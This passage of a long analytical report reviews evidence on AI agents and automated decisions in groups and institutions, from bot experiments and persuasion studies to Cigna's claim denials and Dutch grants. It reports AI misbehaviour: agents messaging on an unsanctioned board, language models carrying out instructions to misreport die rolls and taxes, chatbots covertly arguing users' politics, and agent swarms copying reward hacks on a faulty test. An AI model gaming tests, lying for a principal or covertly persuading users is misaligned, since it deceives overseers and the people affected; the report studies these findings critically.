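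*Form Without Function* (2026) tried to separate the effects of the site's instructions from those of the underlying models by comparing activity before and after the instructions changed. The numbers of posts, comments and upvotes shifted, in some cases overnight, so the study attributes them to the instructions. The agents' flattering tone and limited vocabulary stayed the same, so it attributes those to the models. The first inference is fairly strong because the shifts were so sudden. The second is weaker because the owners' own files also stayed in place, and many of them may have been similar.

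A high posting rate doesn't prove that an account is an AI agent. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that had posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about once every three and a half minutes. A person could hardly have kept that up by hand, but a simple spam program could. The study didn't verify that the accounts were non-human and had no similar human forum for comparison, which it calls its most important gap. The evidence from Moltbook suggests that people set many agents' characters and topics, and that agents then wrote individual posts without approval. That makes the agents participants, but in a network where votes carried little information and few decisions depended on the result.

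AI agents can also form a network that nobody intended. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, which is far better evidence of who started what than posting times on Moltbook. But OpenAI supplied the transcripts, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes that nearly all of them came from a single week. The investigation also had no comparison group, so it can't show how the same agents would have behaved without the board.

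## Experiments with groups of people and machines

An experiment supplies the comparison group that the OpenAI investigation lacked. Researchers give every group the same task and choose at random which ones get a machine member. If the groups with machines do better, it can't be because the most eager groups asked for one. Chance can still produce a difference, but it is less likely to produce a large one as the number of groups grows. The number of people matters less because members of the same group influence one another, so an experiment with 4,000 people in 230 groups provides 230 group results to compare.

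### Random choices in a colouring game

*Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) reports an experiment in which each group was a network of 20 positions. Each player chose green, orange or purple for one position, and the group succeeded when no two linked players had the same colour. Players could see only their own colour and those of the players they were linked to, and they could change colour at any time during the five minutes allowed. Everyone earned $2 for taking part and up to $3 more if the group finished quickly, so nobody gained by holding the others back.

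In some groups, three bots replaced three of the people without the other players knowing. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot compared its colour with its neighbours' and switched if another colour would clash with fewer of them. Some bots always followed this rule, while others picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers also varied whether the bots had the best-connected positions, the least-connected ones or random ones. They tested each of the nine combinations with 20 groups and compared these with 30 groups of people only.

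Of the 30 human-only groups, 20 finished in time, and the median time was 232 seconds. When bots that acted randomly 10% of the time held the best-connected positions, 17 of 20 groups finished in time, and the median was 103 seconds. None of the other eight combinations of randomness and position did clearly better than the human-only groups.

A little randomness helps because a group can get stuck even when every player is choosing sensibly. Suppose Ann and Bob are linked and both green. Ann's other two neighbours are orange and purple, and so are Bob's. Whatever colour Ann picks, she will clash with one neighbour, so she has no reason to change, and neither does Bob. But if Ann turned orange, she would clash with her orange neighbour instead, and that player might be free to turn green. The group needs somebody to make a move like this, which has no immediate benefit, and a bot that sometimes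 picks at random will eventually make one.

With more randomness, the bots start to undo the group's progress. A bot that is random 10% of the time makes a random choice about every 15 seconds, which gives its neighbours time to adjust. At 30%, it makes one about every five seconds, and a bot in a central position can clash with six or more neighbours at once. The game records fit this explanation. Central bots with no randomness reduced the number of clashes but made the stuck ones last longer, while bots at 30% shortened the stuck clashes but caused more clashes overall. Only the bots at 10% reduced both the number of clashes and how long the stuck ones lasted.

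With the 10% bots in central positions, stuck clashes cleared sooner even between pairs of people who weren't connected to any bot. Central players became more willing to try an apparently wrong colour, while players at the edge became steadier. But the more randomly the bots behaved, the less satisfied people were with their neighbours.

The statistical evidence is decent but not overwhelming. If bots made no difference, a single comparison would show a gap as large as the best one about 1.5% of the time, but the chance of at least one such gap in nine comparisons is roughly one in eight. However, a test of all the groups together also found a difference. Shirado and Christakis also told people in 20 further groups which players were bots. These groups solved the problem about as fast as those that didn't know, which is encouraging, although the same team ran both sets.

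It is also unclear how much of the result depended on the helpers being machines. The most successful human groups were those whose best-connected players made a moderate number of apparently wrong choices. Three people told to make such choices occasionally might therefore have done as well as the bots. A program does have the advantage that it will keep following an odd rule even when this annoys its neighbours.

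Other experiments have had mixed results. In their 2024 review, Tsvetkova and colleagues describe a game about forming groups in which bots trained on human behaviour adapted slowly, and mixed teams did worse than teams of only people or only bots. In games where each player can gain by exploiting the others, hidden bots that always cooperated made people more cooperative in one experiment but not in another.

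A bot that changed who dealt with whom was more successful. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), Shirado and Christakis found that a single such bot could increase cooperation, even when people knew it was a bot. It influenced which partners people had without winning arguments or making sacrifices, so its power resembled agenda control more than a vote.

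### A robot that apologises and tells jokes

*Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020) examines how a machine affects how people talk to one another, which is especially hard to measure in field studies. The researchers put 153 people into 51 groups of three and gave each group a humanoid robot as a fourth player. For 30 rounds, the players built railway routes on tablets, and if one player failed, the whole group failed the round. The researchers rigged the game so that every player, including the robot, failed twice.

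The groups differed only in what the robot said at the end of each round. In some groups it said nothing. In others it stated neutral facts, such as the percentage of rounds the group had won. In the rest it made what the researchers call vulnerable statements, which included apologizing for a mistake and remarking that robots make mistakes too.

People with the vulnerable robot talked for an average of 254 seconds during the game, compared with 124 seconds for the neutral robot and 120 for the silent one. Most of the extra talk was between people. Compared with people who had the neutral robot, they also spent more and more time replying to one another as the game went on. Afterwards they were more likely to describe their group as fun, but no more likely to describe it as supportive.

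The robot failed in only two of the 30 rounds, so most of its lines can't have been apologies for its own mistakes. The script also included personal stories and some deliberately corny jokes. To find out which part mattered, the researchers would need a group whose robot only told jokes and another whose robot only apologised.

The experiment also doesn't show that the extra talk was useful. The increase was about four seconds per person per round, and the researchers had predetermined many of the failures. Among loan officers, more conversation would help the baker only if some of it was about the baker's application. The doubling is also a rough estimate, because there were 51 groups and people within each condition differed widely. An earlier study by several of the same researchers, using a limited version of the game, found that people with a vulnerable robot were more likely to explain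 their own mistakes and console teammates. This fits the later result but comes from much the same team and setup.

### Telling a machine to cheat without saying so

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had machines act on people's behalf rather than work beside them, as the robot and the colouring bots had. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a two as a six earned them an extra four cents. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or have a program do it. Those with a program had one of three ways to instruct it: writing a rule for each number, choosing example data to train it on, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

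| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through a program, with a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Through a program, by choosing its training data | about 50% |
| Through a program, by setting a goal | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute this to people's discomfort with seeing themselves as cheats. Writing the rule "if the die shows two, report six" means spelling out the lie, whereas turning a dial towards profit only expresses a wish and leaves the program to work out which numbers to change. A bank's managers could do something similar by telling a lending program to raise profits without asking how.

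Part of the drop to 15% may come from how the researchers defined honesty. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would look honest 14% of the time, compared with one time in three with the training data. This makes the percentages hard to compare across rows. But the main results held when the researchers used different labels on the dial, and when they compared the numbers people reported, or had the program report, instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the exact size of the gaps.

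The team repeated the experiment with 801 people who could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first experiment. This replicates the basic finding well, although the same researchers ran both experiments.

The next experiments used written instructions, which allowed a fair comparison between human and machine agents. People asked for about as much cheating from a language model as from another person. But across the die task and a later task about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. The language models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. People who want to cheat may therefore succeed more often with a machine, even if they give it the same instructions they would give a person.

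Those figures are for GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more or less often. The tested models cheated less when the researchers ended each instruction with an explicit ban on misreporting the die roll. General reminders about fairness worked less well. The most effective ban named the particular kind of lie, which would make it hard for a company to use one rule for every task.

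Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it tended to make them behave better in a game where members of a group risk losing their money unless they contribute enough to a common fund. A 2025 experiment, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found that people were about as generous when someone had chosen to let a language model decide as when the model had taken over at random. These games measure generosity, whereas Köbis and colleagues measured lying for money. The way people instruct the machine also matters, since a person can turn a dial towards profit without thinking about a specific amount but has to commit to one when setting a contribution in advance.

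### Chatbots against champion debaters

A machine can also influence a decision by changing the mind of the person who makes it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI persuaders with human ones. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who might be a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

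The human side had plenty of help. Its 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After 43 of the debaters had spent eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, they were still about four points behind the AI.

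The AI's main advantage was volume. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The researchers changed length and speed together, so they can't say which mattered more.

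Making more claims was associated with greater persuasion, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were very poor at noticing false ones. This affects how much power the companies that supply the models have, because they can influence both how accurate a model is and which positions it will argue for.

The gap between AI and human persuaders was even larger when they asked for donations. Professional fundraisers and an AI each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They raised about 7p more per person than an unrelated chat did, and the AI raised about 21p more.

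But the effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Neither the fundraisers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

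Other experiments support the finding that conversations with AI can change people's views. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two surveys of 19,145 people that language models were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points even when the researchers told the AI to provide only facts and counterarguments. Different teams have found immediate effects on different subjects, which makes this the best-replicated result among the experiments here.

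Findings are less consistent on whether a warning helps. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade weakened its effect on all 60 British policy issues tested. *Just the Facts* found no detectable weakening when people knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but its margin of error allows for a reduction of about six points, so the two results may not conflict. People may also discount an argument about taxes once they know its purpose, but still accept a checkable fact about a supposed conspiracy.

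### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, participants were paid to talk with the AI. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

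Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. On a finer scale, which measures the change against the usual spread of opinion, the open conversation's effect was about 11 times as large. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

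The result doesn't show that people resist hidden arguments when they meet them, because the chatbot had to wait for the policy to come up, and people who mostly want recipes or help with e-mails would give it few chances. A company whose chatbot brought up politics uninvited might have more effect, or might annoy its users into leaving. Even a shift of one percentage point could matter if a popular chatbot pushed everyone in the same direction, since that would be 100,000 people among ten million voters. In the experiment, the chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so its effects on the two sides would have partly cancelled out.

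Commentators have reached similar conclusions. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuasive ability may be difficult to turn into real-world influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and says there is no evidence of such influence in the wild. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who expects chatbots to decide elections, but it would be stronger if such influence were easy to detect. Researchers struggled to isolate the effect of bots even on Twitter, and private conversations with chatbots are harder to observe than public posts.

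### Habits that spread among AI agents

Some experiments use groups made up entirely of machines. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired language models and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. Each model had a record of only its own recent rounds, yet whole populations settled on a single name. Some populations strongly favoured certain names even when individual models had shown no preference. Testing each model separately could therefore miss a bias that appears only when many of them interact.

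Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, studied a more harmful habit, reward hacking. Agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of their code was faulty, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

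Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated when the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, and 4% did when it showed only honest work. To test whether acceptance mattered, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only the label. When Vaid added a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

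Catching the cheat therefore helped, but not nearly enough. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves. Agents seem to treat acceptance partly as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows them how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. If a bank left rejected work visible to its other agents, they might learn from it how to break the bank's rules.

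Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent in each network that cheated every time. Among the others, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is not fully randomised, because Vaid assigned only the planted cheater. Some of the difference could come from other things the agents saw, since in a separate experiment, watching six honest teammates fail increased cheating from 0% to 14%. The experiments with planted records are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes more cheating.

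Warnings were more effective than rejection. Vaid had also planted 64 honest agents in each network. When they posted that the test was faulty, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when they stayed silent.

Cheating did not spread everywhere. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The 20,111 agents in the experiments were copies of six models, which is closer to testing six individuals thousands of times than to testing 20,000 individuals. Vaid notes that another team also found agents copying cheats from teammates, but its Claude model copied far more often than its GPT model. That supports the general finding but suggests that one experiment is not enough to rank the models.

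### From paid tasks to institutions

The stakes in most of these experiments were tiny. In the die task, the rolls added up to 35 and the highest possible report was 60, so someone who cheated as much as possible gained 25 cents. A manager who gives a program a convenient goal might make millions, but might also lose a job or go to prison, so the experiment doesn't show how often managers would do it. Instructions to a machine may also leave better records than a private conversation with a subordinate, which could make managers more careful.

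The colouring game didn't include disagreement about the group's goal, since everyone earned more when the group finished sooner. A wrong colour also did little harm, because a player could change it a second later. A bank can't safely add the same kind of randomness to its lending decisions, because a baker refused a loan at random may have closed the bakery before the bank corrects the decision. The result is more relevant to tasks where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as trying different timetables in a simulation before choosing one.

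The results could also change over time. People worked with Traeger's robot for only one session, and they might like its jokes less after a month. A company that found its agents copying cheats could fix the test or separate the agents. But someone would first have to notice the problem, and a faulty check could more easily go unnoticed in an institution with thousands of tasks than in an experiment with one.

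These experiments are good evidence that a machine's behaviour, or the way people instruct it, can change what a group does, but much weaker evidence of how large the change would be elsewhere. The two kinds of persuasion that Velez and colleagues tested had effects of very different sizes, even though both used chatbots and the same kind of policy question. To learn how a profit target affects its lending, a bank could give the target to the programs in half its branches, chosen at random, give explicit rules to the rest, and compare refusals and unpaid loans after a year. However, the bank would be experimenting on its applicants, some of whom would need the loans, for example to buy an oven.

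## Studies of people reviewing machine recommendations

A bank that doesn't want to experiment on its applicants could have a loan officer review the program's score before deciding on the baker's loan. This protects the baker only if the officer judges the file. If the program gives the baker 540 because it wrongly matched the bakery to a bankrupt firm of the same name, an officer who signs the refusal without noticing shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The opposite mistake is to reject sound advice, as when the score is right and the bakery is close to collapse, but the officer lends anyway because they believe a computer can't understand baking.

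A bank can easily get officers to catch more of the program's errors by telling them to distrust it, but they will also reject more of its good recommendations. The bank needs officers who can tell good recommendations from bad ones, which is much harder to achieve.

### Pairs compared with the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task. In more than 95% of the human-AI pairings, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

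The pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 in Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. But they did worse than the better of the two partners working alone. The second comparison matters more to a bank that can choose between the officer, the program and both.

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better partner (*g*) |
|---|---|
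| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance because it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. The last two rows are the most useful, as they show that adding a person to a stronger machine tended to make the result worse, while adding a machine to a stronger person tended to make it better.

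Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people working with the AI 69%. When the task was identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people working with the AI 90%.

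The hotel result is about what one would expect if people had no idea when to trust the AI. If they followed it on a random 78% of the reviews and their own judgement on the rest, they would get 69% right. No random mixture of 73% and 81% could produce 90%, so the people identifying birds must have been good at choosing when to follow the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at judging advice about it, which fits both results.

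The people checking hotel reviews were still making the decisions. They would have scored 73% by accepting every recommendation, but they rejected some and scored lower. Having the authority to decide therefore doesn't make reviewers accurate, and using it can lower their accuracy. The meta-analysis compares only final results, so it can't show whether people more often accepted bad advice or rejected good advice. Vaccaro and colleagues cite earlier research that found both.

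*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. It draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the same researchers' earlier analysis. Pairs again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again trailed the better partner, by 0.35. This shortfall has persisted despite better models, but its margin of error overlaps with that of the earlier one, so there is no good evidence that pairs have become worse.

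Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new analysis include the AI working alone, so the shortfall is based on less than a tenth of the results. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Vaccaro and colleagues describe these checks as small. The analysis accepts only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the models in it are probably well behind those people use today.

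Pairs did better in both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of a task. For example, a bank could have the program check the accounts while the officer visits the bakery. However, the 2024 analysis included only three experiments with a fixed division of this kind. The earlier analysis found that explanations from the AI made no significant difference, while the later one found larger gains over people alone when the AI explained its output. Both results come from comparing different experiments, so something else about the experiments with explanations may have caused the gains.

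### Judges who received risk scores

Laboratory volunteers usually have little to lose by following or ignoring a machine, whereas judges in Virginia had to decide whether to lock people up. In the early 2000s, the state began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of non-violent felonies. It recommended "diversion", a sentence without jail or prison, for those who scored below a cut-off, but judges could ignore the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges followed only 44% of the recommendations for diversion.

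Comparing defendants just above and just below the cut-off comes close to changing only the baker's score, because the two groups were otherwise very similar. Those just below received the recommendation and those just above did not. Those just above were six percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The score therefore influenced judges' decisions but was far from determining them. If judges had always followed the recommendation, nobody just below the cut-off would have been locked up, and the gap would have been much wider.

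The 44% doesn't measure the score's influence, because judges would presumably have diverted some of the low scorers without a recommendation. They also diverted 16% of the defendants whose scores were too high for one.

Stevenson and Doleac found that judges treated some groups more leniently than others, even when defendants had the same score and the same sentence under the state's ordinary guidelines. Defendants under 23 were six to seven percentage points more likely to get diversion than older defendants, and judges were also more lenient towards women and the unemployed. Among defendants with high scores, black defendants were about three percentage points less likely than white defendants to get diversion.

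Youth explains much of the disagreement between judges and the risk scores. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more previous spells in jail or prison added only nine. Young people reoffend more often, but courts have long treated them as less to blame. After courts began using the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by four percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 percentage points.

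Stevenson and Doleac also checked whether judges were correcting the score's mistakes about risk. They built their own prediction of reoffending and found that it had no relation to the judges' departures. This evidence is limited because their prediction used much the same court records as the official score, so it would have missed anything a judge noticed only in the courtroom. Predictions of this kind also explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, even under ideal conditions.

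The scores did not detectably reduce crime or incarceration. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that if judges had strictly followed the scores, incarceration would have fallen but young people would have received longer sentences. Whether the judges' discretion was a failure therefore depends partly on how much one values leniency toward young defendants.

The scores had an odder effect on sentences for rape. The system could only recommend longer sentences in these cases, yet average sentences fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac think low scores made judges more willing to be lenient because judges could point to the score if the offender committed another crime, and several judges told them so. A loan officer might likewise use a score of 640 as protection in case the baker defaults.

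Virginia's judges had high status and faced no real penalty for ignoring the score. One judge, asked about the score in another study, replied, "I also don't go to psychics." Few loan officers could dismiss a score so openly to their managers. The Virginia case therefore shows that people can keep real authority over a machine's recommendation, but not that they usually do.

### The same override rate in two offices

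The judges rejected 56% of the recommendations for diversion, mostly for reasons that had little to do with error. Regulators in other settings can therefore be badly wrong if they treat a substantial override rate as a sign that people are catching the machine's mistakes.

Suppose a bank's program makes the wrong recommendation in 50 of every 1,000 files. Two offices each handle 1,000 files and override 20 recommendations. In the first office, all 20 of those recommendations were wrong. In the second, the officers pick 20 files at random to look independent. Since 5% of recommendations are wrong, they catch about one error and reverse about 19 correct recommendations.

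| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Errors corrected | 20 | 1 |
| Sound decisions reversed | 0 | 19 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 30 | 68 |

Both offices report an override rate of 2%. But officers in the first office cut the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 30, while those in the second raised it from 50 to 68, so the second office's applicants would be better off without the officers' review.

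If the program made two errors in 1,000 files, a perfect officer would override only 0.2% of them, so a low override rate doesn't prove carelessness. To interpret any override rate, the bank has to know how often the program is wrong and which files the officers changed.

The bank could tell the offices apart by planting ten files in each office's work for which it knows the right decision and has reversed the program's recommendation. The first office catches 40% of errors, so it should catch about four of the ten, and its chance of missing them all is below 1%. The second office would miss all ten about 82% of the time. The bank should also plant some sound recommendations, because otherwise an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

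The planted files have to resemble the program's real mistakes. Any officer would notice an applicant aged 212, but it is much harder to spot that the program has confused two firms with similar names. The bank also has to hide from the officers which files are planted, and withdraw those files before anyone is wrongly refused. The method works only where there is a right answer, so it could test whether a judge notices another person's convictions in a file, but not whether a 20-year-old deserves mercy.

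### Ninety-six seconds per file

Even a skilled officer needs time to find an error. An officer who has to review 300 files in an eight-hour day without breaks has 96 seconds for each. That may be enough to read the score and a summary, but probably not to discover that the program has confused one bakery with another. At four minutes a file, the 300 files would take 20 hours.

The bank could have the officer review 60 files for eight minutes each and let the program decide the other 240, but someone would have to choose the 60. If the officer reviews only the files where the program's confidence is lowest, the officer will never see its high-confidence errors. A random sample avoids this and gives the bank a fair estimate of the program's error rate, but four applicants in five still get an automated decision.

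Some insurers have set comparable limits for doctors. In early 2022, dashboards at the American insurer Cigna listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance and four and a half for hospital discharge decisions, according to an investigation republished by PNHP, an American doctors' group. Some of its medical directors, the doctors who review claims for Cigna, complained that they couldn't do the cases well in four minutes.

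Recorded review times are better evidence that a file was not judged than that it was. Nobody can judge a medical file in one second, so a record of one-second reviews is enough to show that no one judged the files. But a file can be open for ten minutes without anyone judging it, so a record of ten-minute reviews does not show that anyone did.

### Insurance claims denied in batches

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna system called PxDx. It compares each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. When the two don't match, the claim goes to a medical director for denial. According to internal documents cited in the investigation, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average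 of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

A former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 denials took ten seconds. Two former doctors said the claims lacked basic information such as the patient's gender, so even a careful reviewer would have had little information to judge them by. The program was no more sophisticated than a scorecard with a cut-off.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and pointed out that patients had already received the care.

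Patients sued, and the two sides set out their positions in a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). Cigna says that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but doesn't give another. Both sides accept that doctors signed the denials, but they disagree about whether the doctors' authority was real or only formal.

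Cigna's strongest argument is that its coverage policies already contained the medical judgement, so the doctors didn't need to repeat it for every patient. People did choose the rules. In 2014, Cigna officials considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, and added it. But if the rule had already settled the matter, the doctor's signature contributed nothing, though patients had reason to think it did.

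The rule could also be wrong about a particular patient. ProPublica describes a man whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 because the test was "not medically necessary". A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, partly because the man had no record of a deficiency before the test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and overturned the denial. One case can't show how often the system made mistakes. Appeals would also be a poor guide, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. At that rate, 285,000 of 300,000 denials would stand without further review.

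The US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the lawsuit continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The court held that an algorithm's decision doesn't meet that promise just because "a medical director pushes the button". When deciding a motion to dismiss, courts assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

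In the same ruling, the court dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified terms in their plans that entitled them to the money. It also found that three of the six had never had a claim go through PxDx. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposed a timetable in which arguments over whether the case can cover other patients would run into March 2027.

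A similar case against another insurer, UnitedHealth, concerns nH Predict, a program used for patients in skilled nursing facilities. The plaintiffs say the program replaced doctors' decisions, while UnitedHealth says the idea that it makes coverage decisions is a "faulty premise". The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the program and the firm that ran it. The timing is suspicious, but the firm may also have changed other things.

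The court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on whether its designers meant nH Predict to replace doctors, and on how the staff who made recommendations about care were paid, evaluated and disciplined. The documents about staff may be more revealing, because they could show whether employees lost bonuses for departing from the program's prediction, which would have left them little real freedom to do so. If nobody tracked departures, the staff may have been as free to disagree with the program as Virginia's judges were with theirs.

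### Appeals against platforms' decisions

An outsider can also check decisions after they are made. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users take disputes with social media platforms to independent bodies. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*. It disagreed more often about posts that platforms had left up (63%) than about posts they had removed (52%).

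A 59% reversal rate can come from a much lower error rate, because people bring disputes when they think they can win. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and is wrong about 10,000 of them (1%). If users dispute one in 100 of the wrong removals and one in 10,000 of the correct ones, the appeals body receives 100 valid complaints and 99 invalid ones. Even if it judged every case correctly, it would overturn about half of the decisions it reviewed.

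The 59% comes from 2,907 decisions, very few compared with the billions of restrictions in the EU's database. It also combines decisions by software with decisions by moderators, so it can't show which are worse. Most of the rules at issue require judgement, and the Centre's reviewers may sometimes be wrong.

In another 7,378 cases, the platform didn't supply the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. Counting those as reversals would raise the rate to 88%, but nobody had judged the posts. Most of these cases were about suspended accounts, and platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, which left reviewers no better able to judge it than if they'd had one second to read it.

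The Centre takes 65 days on average to issue a decision, and platforms don't have to carry it out, so a user who wins may not get the post back. The Centre is still pressing platforms to report consistently whether they carry out its decisions.

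## Case histories of public decisions given to machines

An agency can also stop having anyone look at ordinary cases, as two Dutch agencies had done by the early 1990s. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how computers changed the award of student grants and the punishment of speeding drivers in the Netherlands. They focus on discretion, an official's freedom to choose how a rule applies to a particular person, and distinguish three stages of bureaucracy, street-level, screen-level and system-level.

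### Dutch student grants

In a street-level bureaucracy, caseworkers deal with people directly and have a lot of discretion. Officials in the Dutch grants department had to judge whether each student was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant. Caseworkers largely made these decisions, though managers had to sign them. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing. Officials once gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

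Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. To print standard letters, for example, a computer needs a fixed set of outcomes, and officials can only sort students into those outcomes consistently if they collect the same information about everyone. By the early 1980s, the computer was proposing decisions that officials could accept or reject, though Bovens and Zouridis write that in practice officials just pressed a button to accept.

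A 1986 law then set out the assessment in great detail. Staff typed students' forms into the computer, which made the decision and printed it. A person assessed the application only if the student objected.

Bovens and Zouridis use "screen-level" for this whole period, but it includes two different arrangements. The official who pressed the button could still reject the computer's proposal, while the typist had nothing to reject. In the terms used here, the program had gone from advising to deciding. Caseworkers' discretion therefore mostly disappeared from the job rather than passing to the people at the screens.

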